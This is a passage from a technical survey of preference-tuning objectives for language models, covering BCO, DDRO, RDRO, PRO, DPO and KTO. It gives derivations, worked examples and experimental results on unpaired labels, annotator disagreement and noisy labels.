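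The proof is short. Write r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the good and the bad answer. Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the classifier's total loss is

log[(1 + e^(−r_w))·(1 + e^(r_l))] = log[1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l)) + e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l)].

The DPO loss is log[1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l))]. The classifier loss has two more positive terms inside the logarithm, e^(−r_w) and e^(r_l), so it is always larger than the DPO loss. Training that lowers the classifier loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Each part of the classifier loss contains only one answer, so its average can be computed without knowing which answers were paired.

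The classifier loss can be a very loose upper bound on the DPO loss. If the good answer has a reward of 3 and the bad answer has a reward of 1, the DPO loss is 0.13 but the classifier loss is 1.36. Nearly all of the classifier loss comes from the bad answer, which is misclassified as good because its reward is above zero. The DPO loss is low because it depends only on how far the good answer's reward exceeds the bad answer's.

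Subtracting a number δ from both rewards leaves their difference and the DPO loss unchanged, so the proof still holds. The two extra terms become e^(−(r_w − δ)) and e^(r_l − δ), and their sum is smallest when δ is halfway between the rewards. The halfway point here is δ = 2, which turns the rewards into 1 and −1 and reduces the classifier loss to 0.63. Jung and colleagues call this the reward shift.

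Unpaired data has no pairs from which to take a midpoint, so BCO uses a single δ for all prompts. It adds the average reward of the good answers to that of the bad answers and halves the result, keeping a moving average during training. The loss is

−log σ(r_θ(x, y) − δ) if y is good,

−w(x)·log σ(δ − r_θ(x, y)) if y is bad,

where w(x) is a weight that corrects for differences between the prompts in the two sets.

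A shared δ loses much of the benefit when rewards differ between prompts. Suppose one prompt has a good response with reward 3 and a bad one with reward 1, while another prompt has rewards of −1 and −3. The DPO loss is 0.13 for both prompts. The average good reward is 1 and the average bad reward is −1, so δ is 0 and leaves the rewards unchanged. The classifier loss therefore stays at 1.36 for both prompts.

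KTO's reference point z0 has the same weakness, because all examples in a microbatch share one estimate. But BCO computes δ from the labelled answers, without KTO's extra pass through the model, and δ can be negative, unlike z0. If every implicit reward falls by 5, δ eventually falls by 5 too, and the BCO loss returns to its earlier value. Subtracting δ therefore makes the loss insensitive to the overall likelihood of the answers, as in DPO, whereas a plain classifier's loss would depend on it.

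BCO also keeps the logarithm that KTO drops. At β = 0.1 and δ = 0, a good answer with a log-ratio of −48 receives 99% of the maximum upward push in BCO but has almost no influence in KTO.

### When good and bad answers have different prompts

The proof assumes that the good and bad answers respond to the same prompts. A chatbot that writes well but codes badly would instead collect its thumbs-up mostly on writing and its thumbs-down mostly on code. BCO corrects for this by weighting each bad answer by

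w(x) = P(good | x)/P(bad | x),

which a small text-embedding model and logistic regression estimate from the prompt alone. If prompts of a certain kind get a thumbs-up 80% of the time, a bad answer to one of them has a weight of 4. At 20%, the weight is 0.25. Complaints therefore count least where the model fails most often, because the correction makes the bad set resemble the prompts in the good set.

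Jung and colleagues tested this by taking single answers from UltraFeedback and labelling those with the top helpfulness score of 5 as good and all others as bad. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B on answers by GPT-3.5-turbo and had GPT-4 compare the results with those answers:

| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Classifier only | 12.18% |
| With reward shift | 13.75% |
| With prompt weights | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

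The gain depends on how well the weights are estimated. With one logistic regression instead of eight, the win rate was 14.60%. Weighting the good answers instead of the bad ones worked best on one of three datasets but did worse than no weighting on another.

On ordinary preference pairs, where the good and bad responses share the same prompts, the shift alone made the classifier competitive with DPO. KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. On the unpaired data, KTO did not improve StableLM in two of three cases. However, every method used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, which may partly explain its weaker results. The tests covered two base models, and the conference version by Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) extends them to four.

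### Estimating a ratio of distributions

The justification for BCO still depends on its relation to DPO. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) aim to avoid any assumption about how people choose. They treat good answers as samples from a distribution p⁺(y|x) and bad answers as samples from p⁻(y|x), and train the model to reproduce p⁺.

Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B equally often, and annotators label A good 60% of the time and B good 40% of the time. A then makes up 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, so the ratio p⁻/p⁺ is 0.67 for A and 1.5 for B. A classifier can learn such ratios from examples without a model of either p⁺ or p⁻, as in noise-contrastive estimation.

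To connect the ratio with the language model, DDRO assumes that the reference model wrote all the answers and that annotators label the same fraction t of them good for every prompt. Then

π_ref = t·p⁺ + (1 − t)·p⁻.

Dividing by p⁺ and rearranging gives p⁻/p⁺ = (π_ref/p⁺ − t)/(1 − t). The model in training takes the place of p⁺:

g_θ = (π_ref/π_θ − t)/(1 − t).

The DDRO loss is the average of log(1 + g_θ) over good answers plus the average of log(1 + 1/g_θ) over bad ones. It is smallest when g_θ equals the true ratio, which happens when π_θ equals p⁺. In the example, the trained model would write A 60% of the time.

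### What consistency guarantees

A method is statistically consistent if the model it learns converges to the correct one as the amount of data grows. Higuchi and Suzuki argue that Bradley-Terry methods lack this property because people may not choose according to the formula, in which case more data brings the model closer to the wrong answer. Their proof uses a cycle of three preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce. They make the same objection to KTO, arguing that its results depend on whether prospect theory describes people's preferences correctly, but they give no proof for KTO.

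DDRO's guarantee depends on how "true human preference" is defined. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the distribution of answers that annotators label good. This distribution does not represent cyclic preferences either. In the earlier 70% cycle with equally common answers, labelling the winners good makes p⁺ equal to the reference model, so training should change nothing, as with IPO.

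Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone also converges to p⁺, because p⁺ is the distribution that makes those answers most probable. At t = ½, the DDRO loss on good answers is the supervised fine-tuning loss plus a constant. Consistency is therefore no reason to prefer DDRO to supervised fine-tuning. The reason would have to be that training on the bad answers as well improves results in practice.

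Higuchi and Suzuki also bound the error for a finite dataset. The bound contains the factor 1/m², where m is the probability of the least likely good answer. If each token has a probability of ½, an answer of a hundred tokens has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the factor is about 10⁶⁰. The bound shows that the error approaches zero as the dataset grows, but it gives no useful estimate of how much data a developer needs.

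### Why the direct ratio is unstable

Without further changes, DDRO training produces spikes in the gradient. Takahashi and colleagues trace them to the ratio p⁻/p⁺, which has no upper limit and becomes infinite for an answer that occurs only among the bad answers.

The loss on bad answers can produce a spike. Let q = π_θ/π_ref. At t = ½ the loss on a bad answer is log 2 − log(2 − q), and the downward push on its log-probability is q/(2 − q). This push is 1 at the start of training, when q = 1, but 199 at q = 1.99. Beyond q = 2 the loss is undefined. A hundred-token answer reaches q = 2 when each token is on average only about 0.7% more likely than under π_ref.

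Higuchi and Suzuki suppress the spikes by applying log σ to the loss on each example. At q = 1.99 this reduces the push from 199 to 0.99. It also weakens the push on good answers that have become unlikely, much as KTO's curve does.

Takahashi and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds for the altered loss, and the example with A and B confirms this. The smoothed loss is lowest when the model writes A 80% of the time instead of 60%. If two thirds or more of the good answers were A, the model would write only A. The penalty for drift does not prevent this, because Higuchi and Suzuki leave it out of the gradient to keep training stable.

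### A ratio with a ceiling

RDRO replaces p⁻/p⁺ with the relative density ratio,

p⁺/(t·p⁺ + (1 − t)·p⁻),

which compares good answers with the mixture of all answers and can never exceed 1/t. Under DDRO's assumption the denominator is π_ref, so the model's version of the ratio is simply π_θ/π_ref. In the example it should be 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Writing T for the log-ratio, the loss is

−log σ(T) − t·log σ(−T) for a good answer,

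−(1 − t)·log σ(−T) for a bad answer.

Takahashi and colleagues write α for t and use an equivalent form. The coefficient on each answer's gradient stays between −1 and t for good answers and between 0 and 1 − t for bad ones, so no single answer's ratio can cause a spike. The upward push on a good answer stops when T reaches log(1/t), so Takahashi and colleagues omit the separate drift penalty.

At t = ½, RDRO is identical to the pairwise NCA loss with β = 1, and a good answer can become at most twice as likely. That is a small change for a long answer, and much smaller than the change DPO trains toward at its usual settings.

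The error bound no longer contains 1/m², but it is still not very informative about real training because the error is the squared difference between probabilities of whole answers. When these probabilities are around 10⁻³⁰, almost any model has an error close to zero.

Both density-ratio methods also rely on conditions that their experiments did not meet. Some prompts are harder than others, so t is not constant, and the answers in UltraFeedback came from other models. With such answers, RDRO multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the relative ratio and does not reproduce p⁺. The result may still be useful, but the consistency proof does not cover it.

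### Experiments with density ratios

Higuchi and Suzuki trained three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B on UF-G, a set of single UltraFeedback answers labelled for helpfulness. They also trained DDRO and DPO on UltraFeedback pairs, which they split into separate answers for DDRO. Llama 3 70B judged the models' answers on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length:

| Model | KTO, UF-G | BCO, UF-G | DDRO, UF-G | DPO, pairs | DDRO, split pairs |
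|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 73.6% | 42.8% | 58.4% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 72.1% | 49.3% | 57.4% | 58.9% | 67.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73.4% | 64.7% | 59.9% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | 66.4% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 55.6% | 59.7% |

DDRO beat DPO on every model, even though splitting the pairs discards information. It lost to KTO by about 14 to 15 points, a gap Higuchi and Suzuki describe as "slightly" in KTO's favor. DDRO did best of the three unpaired methods on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, though its lead over BCO was at most about 2 points. On several other benchmarks, these models did too poorly for the scores to distinguish the methods. The Pythia models solved at most about 3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems and scored about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, which is no better than guessing.

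Takahashi and colleagues used newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, and repeated each run three times. One of their datasets was UF-G. The other, MIX-14K, consists of split preference pairs, so every prompt has both a good and a bad answer, and DPO could train on the original pairs. The AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Data | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
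|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G | KTO | 5.2% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| UF-G | DDRO | 5.4% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| UF-G | RDRO | 5.6% | 8.9% | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| MIX-14K | DDRO | 5.2% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| MIX-14K | RDRO | 5.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Original pairs | DPO | 7.1% | 12.4% | 10.1% | 16.0% |

RDRO's advantage over DDRO is clearest on UF-G, where each prompt has only one answer, and disappears on MIX-14K. DPO was well ahead on both Qwen models and behind on both Llama models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Llama 8B trained on UF-G scored 0.70 with RDRO, 0.62 with DDRO and 0.19 with KTO. When it was trained on MIX-14K, it scored between 0.67 and 0.70 with all three methods.

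KTO's ranking reverses between the two studies, and the difference in learning rates is a likely reason. Higuchi and Suzuki trained KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, as its inventors recommend, and DDRO at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Takahashi and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method. The base models and judges also differed, so the results do not show whether density ratios are better than KTO's loss when both are well tuned. Takahashi and colleagues did not test BCO.

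### Splitting the DPO loss

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, show that the DPO loss itself can use single answers. For two answers y₁ and y₂, let d be the difference between their implicit rewards and p the probability that people prefer y₁. The average DPO loss is −p·log σ(d) − (1 − p)·log σ(−d). Because log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d, this equals

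−(p − ½)·d − ½·[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

If the rewards are 3 and 1 and y₁ is certain to be preferred, the two parts are −1 and 1.13, which add up to the DPO loss of 0.13.

Only the first part depends on the labels. Since d is a difference, this part separates into one term for each answer: the answer's implicit reward multiplied by (its average win probability − ½). A good/bad label or a rating, minus its average over the answers, can replace the factor in parentheses. If 1% of the answers are good, each good answer has weight 0.99 and each bad one −0.01, so the total weights of the two groups are equal in size without the adjustment that KTO requires.

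The second part penalizes drift and is lowest when d = 0. It would keep the model close to π_ref if it were calculated over all possible answers. DPO calculates it only for the labelled pairs, so both answers in a pair can become less likely together. PRO accounts for the unlabelled answers by grouping them into a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response has a probability close to 1 under both models and an implicit reward close to 0. In practice, PRO therefore compares the labelled answers with a baseline near zero.

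Guo and colleagues prove that an optimum exists if the weight on this penalty is high enough. With a low weight, the loss can keep falling as the probability of a bad answer approaches zero.

The comparison used Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, with the best β chosen for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 20.5% for PRO with good/bad labels, 20.2% for PRO with pairs, 18.4% for DPO, 17.4% for KTO and 17.2% for NCA. Both versions of PRO scored 6.06 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.03 for NCA, 5.98 for KTO and 5.52 for DPO. With four scored answers per prompt, PRO scored 49.5% on TruthfulQA and NCA scored 45.8%, but they were within a point of each other on three other benchmarks.

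In a harder test, Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the good answers from Anthropic-HH. With the settings that had worked best on the full data, Pythia 6.9B produced repetitive nonsense and won only 5.6% of comparisons when trained with PRO and 22.6% when trained with KTO. Raising PRO's penalty weight from 2.5 to 17.5 increased its win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it reached on the full data. Balancing the labels automatically was therefore not enough when good examples were scarce, and PRO also needed a much stronger penalty. When Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the bad answers instead, both methods reached about 48% without any such change.

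### The objectives side by side

The guarantees in this table hold only under each method's own assumptions, and the good/bad labels may come from split pairs.

| Objective | Data needed | What is compared | What sets the baseline | Guarantee claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Preferred and rejected answer | The rejected answer | Optimal model for reward minus drift penalty, if Bradley-Terry holds |
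| IPO | Pairs | Preferred and rejected answer, with a fixed target gap | The rejected answer | Limited drift even with unanimous verdicts |
| KTO | Good/bad labels | Each answer and the model's average answer | Estimated divergence from π_ref, never below zero | Maximises a value function modelled on prospect theory |
| InfoNCA | Several scored answers per prompt | Answers to one prompt | The other answers | Ideal model, if β = 1 |
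| NCA | Several scored answers per prompt | Each answer's probability under π_θ and π_ref | An implicit reward of zero | Ideal model, if β = 1 |
| BCO | Good/bad labels | Good and bad answers, through a classifier | δ, halfway between the average good and bad rewards | Upper bound on the DPO loss |
| DDRO | Good/bad labels on the reference model's answers | Distributions of bad and good answers | π_ref and the share of good labels | Convergence to the distribution of good answers, without smoothing |
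| RDRO | Good/bad labels on the reference model's answers | Distributions of good answers and all answers | π_ref, with a ceiling of 1/t | Convergence to the distribution of good answers |
| PRO | Pairs, good/bad labels or scores | Labelled answers, each other and all unlabelled answers | The hyper response | An optimum that fixes likelihoods, if the penalty is strong enough |

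## What does each objective do when people disagree or mislabel?

Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. Some disagreements are mistakes, and others arise because people want different things from an answer. A preference dataset usually records only the votes, so a training loss treats both the same way. At β = 1, DPO and pairwise NCA settle at a point that depends on how the vote split, while KTO keeps moving the model towards the majority's choice.

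### One prompt and a 60/40 vote

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of voters prefer A. Let β = 1, and let a be the probability that the trained model gives to A. The figures below come from solving the three losses directly, not from a published experiment.

For DPO, write d for the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The average loss over the votes is

−0.6·log σ(d) − 0.4·log σ(−d).

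Its slope is σ(d) − 0.6, so the minimum is at d = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. At β = 1, training therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of A by 1.5. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5 and A's probability ends at 0.6. If it gives A a probability of only 0.3, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.64 and A's probability ends at 0.39. In that case B remains more likely than A, although most voters prefer A.

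For pairwise NCA, the loss derived earlier averages to

−0.6·log σ(r_A) − 0.4·log σ(r_B) − ½·log σ(−r_A) − ½·log σ(−r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the two implicit rewards. The forces on A balance when exp(r_A) = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and those on B when exp(r_B) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. NCA therefore aims to make A 1.2 times as likely as before and B 0.8 times as likely. Starting from 0.5 each, this gives 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1, so the minimum is exactly at 0.6. Starting from 0.3 and 0.7, it gives 0.36 and 0.56, which sum to only 0.92. The model has to compromise, and the minimum is where

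−0.6/a + 1.1/(a + 0.3) + 0.4/(1 − a) − 0.9/(1.7 − a) = 0.

Solving this numerically gives a ≈ 0.379, slightly below DPO's result.

KTO splits every vote into one good and one bad answer, so A gets 60% good labels and B gets 40%. Write u for an answer's log-ratio minus the reference point z0. With both weights equal to 1, the average loss is

1 − 0.2·σ(u_A) + 0.2·σ(u_B).

It falls when u_A rises and when u_B falls. KTO holds z0 fixed during each update, so making A more likely always does both, and there is no point at which the forces balance. The next table shows the push on the log-odds of A (the negative of the loss's slope) when the reference model gives each answer 0.5:

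| Probability of A | DPO | Pairwise NCA | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.050 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | +0.049 |
| 0.90 | −0.30 | −0.24 | +0.024 |
| 0.99 | −0.39 | −0.38 | +0.003 |

KTO's push toward A weakens but never reverses, so a real training run stops before A's probability reaches 1. If the reference model gives A a probability of only 0.3, the initial push is also +0.05, and with enough training A becomes more likely than B.

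Under DPO and NCA, the probabilities agree with the votes only when β = 1. At the more usual β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, which raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.98, or from 0.3 to 0.96. Pairwise NCA raises it to about 0.95 and 0.93 from the same starting points. With common settings and enough training, a model trained with any of the three objectives gives the majority's answer most of the time.

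Averaging annotators' scores hides their disagreement before training begins. If 60% of annotators give A a 10 and B a 0, and the rest do the reverse, the average scores are 6 and 4. Training on these averages produces the same model as if every annotator had given A a 6 and B a 4. With α = β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, both InfoNCA and NCA converge to a probability of 0.88 for A. At α = 0.01, the default of Chen and colleagues, A ends up with almost all the probability.

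### What the KTO theorem claims

Ethayarajh and colleagues give a general version of this example as their Theorem 4.3. Let a share p of the votes, more than half, favour y_a over y_b. If

p^(1/β)·π_ref(y_a|x) < (1 − p)^(1/β)·π_ref(y_b|x),

the optimal DPO model gives the minority's answer y_b the higher probability. A KTO update, by contrast, makes y_a more likely relative to y_b, provided that λ_D = λ_U. The second case above meets the condition, since 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority loses only if the reference model favours the other answer by more than 58 to 1. For answers of a hundred tokens that is a difference of about 4% per token, so the case is not exotic.

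The current theorem concerns the direction of an update. An earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that the optimal KTO model "will strictly produce" the majority's answer. Whether this holds depends on how one treats z0. If z0 is recalculated for every candidate model, as its definition requires, the KTO loss in the example with an even start is lowest when A has a probability slightly above 0.99. As A approaches certainty, z0 rises almost as much as A's log-ratio and cancels most of the gain. Actual training never takes a gradient through z0, so it keeps raising A's probability past this point. The difference between 0.99 and 1 hardly matters in practice, but the proof supports only the current wording.

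The condition λ_D = λ_U also matters. The net push on A is proportional to 0.6·λ_D − 0.4·λ_U, and the net push on B to 0.4·λ_D − 0.6·λ_U. If good labels weigh 1.5 times as much as bad ones, the net push on B is zero. If bad labels weigh 2.25 times as much as good ones, matching the median loss aversion in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, KTO pushes both answers down. A real language model can then move probability to a third answer that nobody has rated.

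### Random error and real disagreement

Whether a model should follow the majority depends on why the voters disagreed. Suppose all voters share one standard and 40% of them misjudged the answers. Then A is the better answer, and a model that writes B 40% of the time reproduces the voters' mistakes. KTO's behaviour is right in this case, and DPO's result from a start of 0.3 is the worst, because B remains more likely than A.

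Suppose instead that 60% of users want a short explanation and 40% want a detailed one. Under majority rule, the model always gives the short answer, which satisfies 60% of users and never satisfies the others. Under the proportional outcome, it gives the short answer 60% of the time, which satisfies everyone some of the time but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users on average. A model that matched its answer to the kind of user asking could do better than either, but none of the three losses can train it to do so from votes that do not identify the voters.

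Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, including that of the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. They add that the annotators behind common datasets do not represent the wider population, so a majority among annotators may be a minority among users. Because models also influence what their users come to prefer, wide use of KTO could make preferences more uniform. However, they argue that good/bad labels are cheap enough to collect from under-represented groups, which would let developers serve different models to different users. That remedy separates the groups before training and does not change how the loss resolves a conflict within one dataset.

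DPO matches the split in people's preferences only when β = 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. In every other case, the reference model's probabilities or the choice of β shift the outcome, so DPO doesn't guarantee fairness either. A developer who wants to preserve real differences between people has to record which response each person preferred.

### How much weight a wrong label gets

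Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no majority label to compare it with. Only a conflict with what the model has learned from other examples can reveal a wrong label. In such a conflict, an answer with a low implicit reward is labelled good, or one with a high implicit reward is labelled bad.

DPO, pairwise NCA and KTO differ most when people disagree or mislabel. When the model is wrong about a preferred answer by 5 in implicit reward, the gradient is about 99% of its maximum under DPO and pairwise NCA, but only about 3% of its maximum under KTO.

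Suppose that late in training, 20% of labels are wrong and the model already separates good answers from bad ones by 5 in implicit reward. Under DPO, each correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.007 and each mislabelled pair 0.993, so the mislabelled pairs supply 97% of the total weight (0.2 × 0.993 out of 0.204). Under KTO, answers 5 above and 5 below the reference point have equal weight, so the wrong labels supply 20% of the weight, the same as their share of the data.

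Ethayarajh and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that an answer's contribution to the KTO gradient tends to zero as its distance from the reference point grows without limit in either direction, as long as the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They call this a possible "blessing in disguise" when the label is wrong, but warn that KTO may underfit complex data when examples are correctly labeled but hard to learn.

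Every log-ratio is zero when training begins, so a desirable answer can reach −50 only if training on the other examples has made it much less likely. KTO therefore discounts answers that conflict with the rest of the data. These include mislabelled answers, but also correct exceptions, such as a refusal that is right for one unusual prompt in a dataset that mostly rewards helpful compliance.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data as a remedy. For an answer 50 below the reference point, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 raises β·σ·(1 − σ) from about 0.0007 to 0.0039, roughly a sixfold increase. Mislabelled answers at that distance also gain six times as much influence, so changing β shifts the trade-off between learning from hard examples and ignoring mislabelled ones without removing it.

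*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers some evidence on how often this kind of inference goes wrong. It describes a version of DPO that uses the model's own margins between answers to flag pairs whose labels look reversed. When labels in the training data were flipped at random, at most half of the flagged pairs had been flipped. KTO works on single answers and flags nothing explicitly, but both methods use the model's current scores to determine which labels get less influence.

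Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for data with enough noise or contradictions. They also use this reasoning to explain why KTO matched or beat DPO on public datasets, which combine feedback from many people who probably disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* repeats the advice and lists noisy labels among the reasons to choose KTO. The explanation is plausible, but the KTO experiments did not test it because they did not vary the amount of noise.

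### Losses that cancel random errors

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give a more general account of which losses tolerate random errors. They call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. In preference tuning, z is the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. If a share ε of the labels is reversed at random, the expected loss on a pair becomes

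(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·K.

Suppose z is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. If the losses at z and −z always add up to the same constant, randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels only multiplies the expected loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the minimum does not move. DPO's loss, −log σ(z), does not meet this condition, because the sum −log σ(z) − log σ(−z) is 1.39 at z = 0 and 5.01 at z = 5. With 20% of labels reversed, the best z for an otherwise certain preference drops from infinity to log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. DPO still puts the better answer ahead, but by less.

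The sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = 1 − σ(z), is symmetric. KTO's loss has the same form when both weights are 1. It is 1 − σ(u) for a good label and σ(u) for a bad one, and the two sum to 1. Randomly reversing good and bad labels therefore shrinks KTO's updates without changing their direction. Pairwise NCA consists of log σ terms and lacks this property.

The identity also explains the majority rule. A 60/40 vote has the same expected loss as a unanimous vote with 40% of the labels reversed, and 1 − 2 × 0.4 gives the factor of 0.2 in the KTO loss above. A symmetric loss cannot cancel random errors while preserving the size of a real minority, because both enter the formula as ε. Nishimori and colleagues describe the same limit when they show that symmetric losses recover the order of the rewards but not their magnitudes. They prove that the correct order is enough for the trained model to earn a higher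 average reward than the reference model.

The result also extends to errors that are more common in one direction. Swapping the two answers in a pair reverses its label, so swapping them at random averages out the two error rates. This doesn't work for KTO, which labels answers individually. If people mark 30% of satisfactory experiences as bad and never make the opposite mistake, an answer that satisfies 60% of users receives only 42% good labels, and KTO makes it less likely.

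For both methods, the guarantee assumes that the chance of a labeling error does not depend on the answers being compared. Nishimori and colleagues call this a limitation, since annotators probably make more mistakes when two answers are similar. Their guarantee also applies only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

### Experiments with reversed labels

To test such losses, researchers reverse a known share of the labels and measure how much worse the trained model becomes, but the original labels already contain errors. If two annotators each err independently and every pair has one right answer, an agreement rate of 73% implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time. Reversing a random 20% of the labels would raise the error rate to about 30%.

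Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit has the higher reward, and tested how often each model picked the larger digit. As the share of reversed labels rose from 0 to 40%, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% with the Bradley-Terry loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. Reversed labels do not move the sigmoid loss's ideal minimum, but they weaken the signal, which makes it harder to find with limited data. A third loss, 1 − z, is also symmetric but reached only 77.7% with no reversed labels, so symmetry alone does not ensure high accuracy.

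They then trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' answers with reference answers for helpfulness:

| Data | Loss | 0% reversed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Anthropic-HH | Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
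| UltraFeedback | Sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss was ahead at every level of label reversal, and its lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points on Anthropic-HH and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. More than half of the final lead was present before any labels were reversed, which may reflect errors already in the data or some other advantage of the loss. A DPO variant that was given the true error rate and corrected for it did no better than DPO. The averages cover ten sets of sampled answers, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

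This indirectly supports KTO, whose loss has the same curve. But the sigmoid loss compares two answers to one prompt, while KTO compares one answer with an estimated reference point, and Nishimori and colleagues tested neither KTO nor NCA. Other experiments with reversed labels also focus on DPO and its variants, but they help show how much damage a robust loss would have to prevent.

The damage from reversed labels varies widely. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), reversing 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model by 16 to 19 points in four settings, three to four times the loss in the experiments of Nishimori and colleagues. IPO lost 6 to 17 points. Dr.DPO, which trains for a range of plausible label distributions instead of only the recorded one, lost 4 to 12. *CompassDPO* (2026) also finds that DPO is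 highly sensitive when up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset are reversed, and that Dr.DPO is the most robust of the existing methods. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), however, another robust variant, DPO-PRO, beat both DPO and Dr.DPO at the higher of two noise levels.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compares its method, trained with some labels reversed, with ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. A judge preferred the paper's method 53.4% of the time when 10% of labels were reversed, 53.7% at 20% and 55.1% at 30%. Ordinary DPO was trained without these artificial errors, so part of the method's small lead must come from something other than correcting them.

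Errors that depend on the answers are harder to resist. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH and measured how often the implicit reward ranked test pairs correctly, after reversing labels either at random or in a way that depended on the answers' lengths:

| Labels reversed | DPO, at random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, at random | Dr.DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
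| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Reversing 10% of the labels based on length harmed DPO more than reversing 40% at random. Dr.DPO resisted the random errors and the lowest rate of length-based errors, but at higher rates of length-based error it ranked pairs worse than chance. A consistent bias gives the model a pattern to learn, and correctly labelled pairs that contradict the pattern can then look mislabelled. KTO can fail in the same way, because its discounting reduces the influence of examples that conflict with what the model has learned, even if the model has learned the wrong pattern.

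## What kind of feedback should be collected for each objective?

Developers often decide what to ask annotators before they choose a loss, which limits the losses they can use. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. KTO needs one answer and a good/bad label. InfoNCA and NCA can use a score for every answer to a prompt, but they need at least two answers. With only one, that answer's soft label is always 1, so InfoNCA's loss is always zero, and NCA's loss is lowest when training leaves the answer's likelihood unchanged.

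The forms of feedback also differ in how much consistency they require from annotators. In a comparison, it doesn't matter whether the annotator is strict or lenient, because the same person judges both answers. The same holds for scores if one person scores all the answers to a prompt, since adding a constant to every score leaves the soft labels of InfoNCA and NCA unchanged. If different people score the answers, a strict annotator can make a good answer look like the worst of the set. A good/bad label depends on the annotator's standard, and KTO cannot distinguish a "bad" label caused by a strict annotator from one caused by a poor answer. Good/bad labels therefore need clearer instructions, although they take less work per answer.

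### Turning pairs into labels

Most public preference datasets contain pairs. To use them for KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every preferred answer good and every rejected answer bad, which turns n pairs into 2n examples. They call this assumption naive and expect a more careful conversion to work better.

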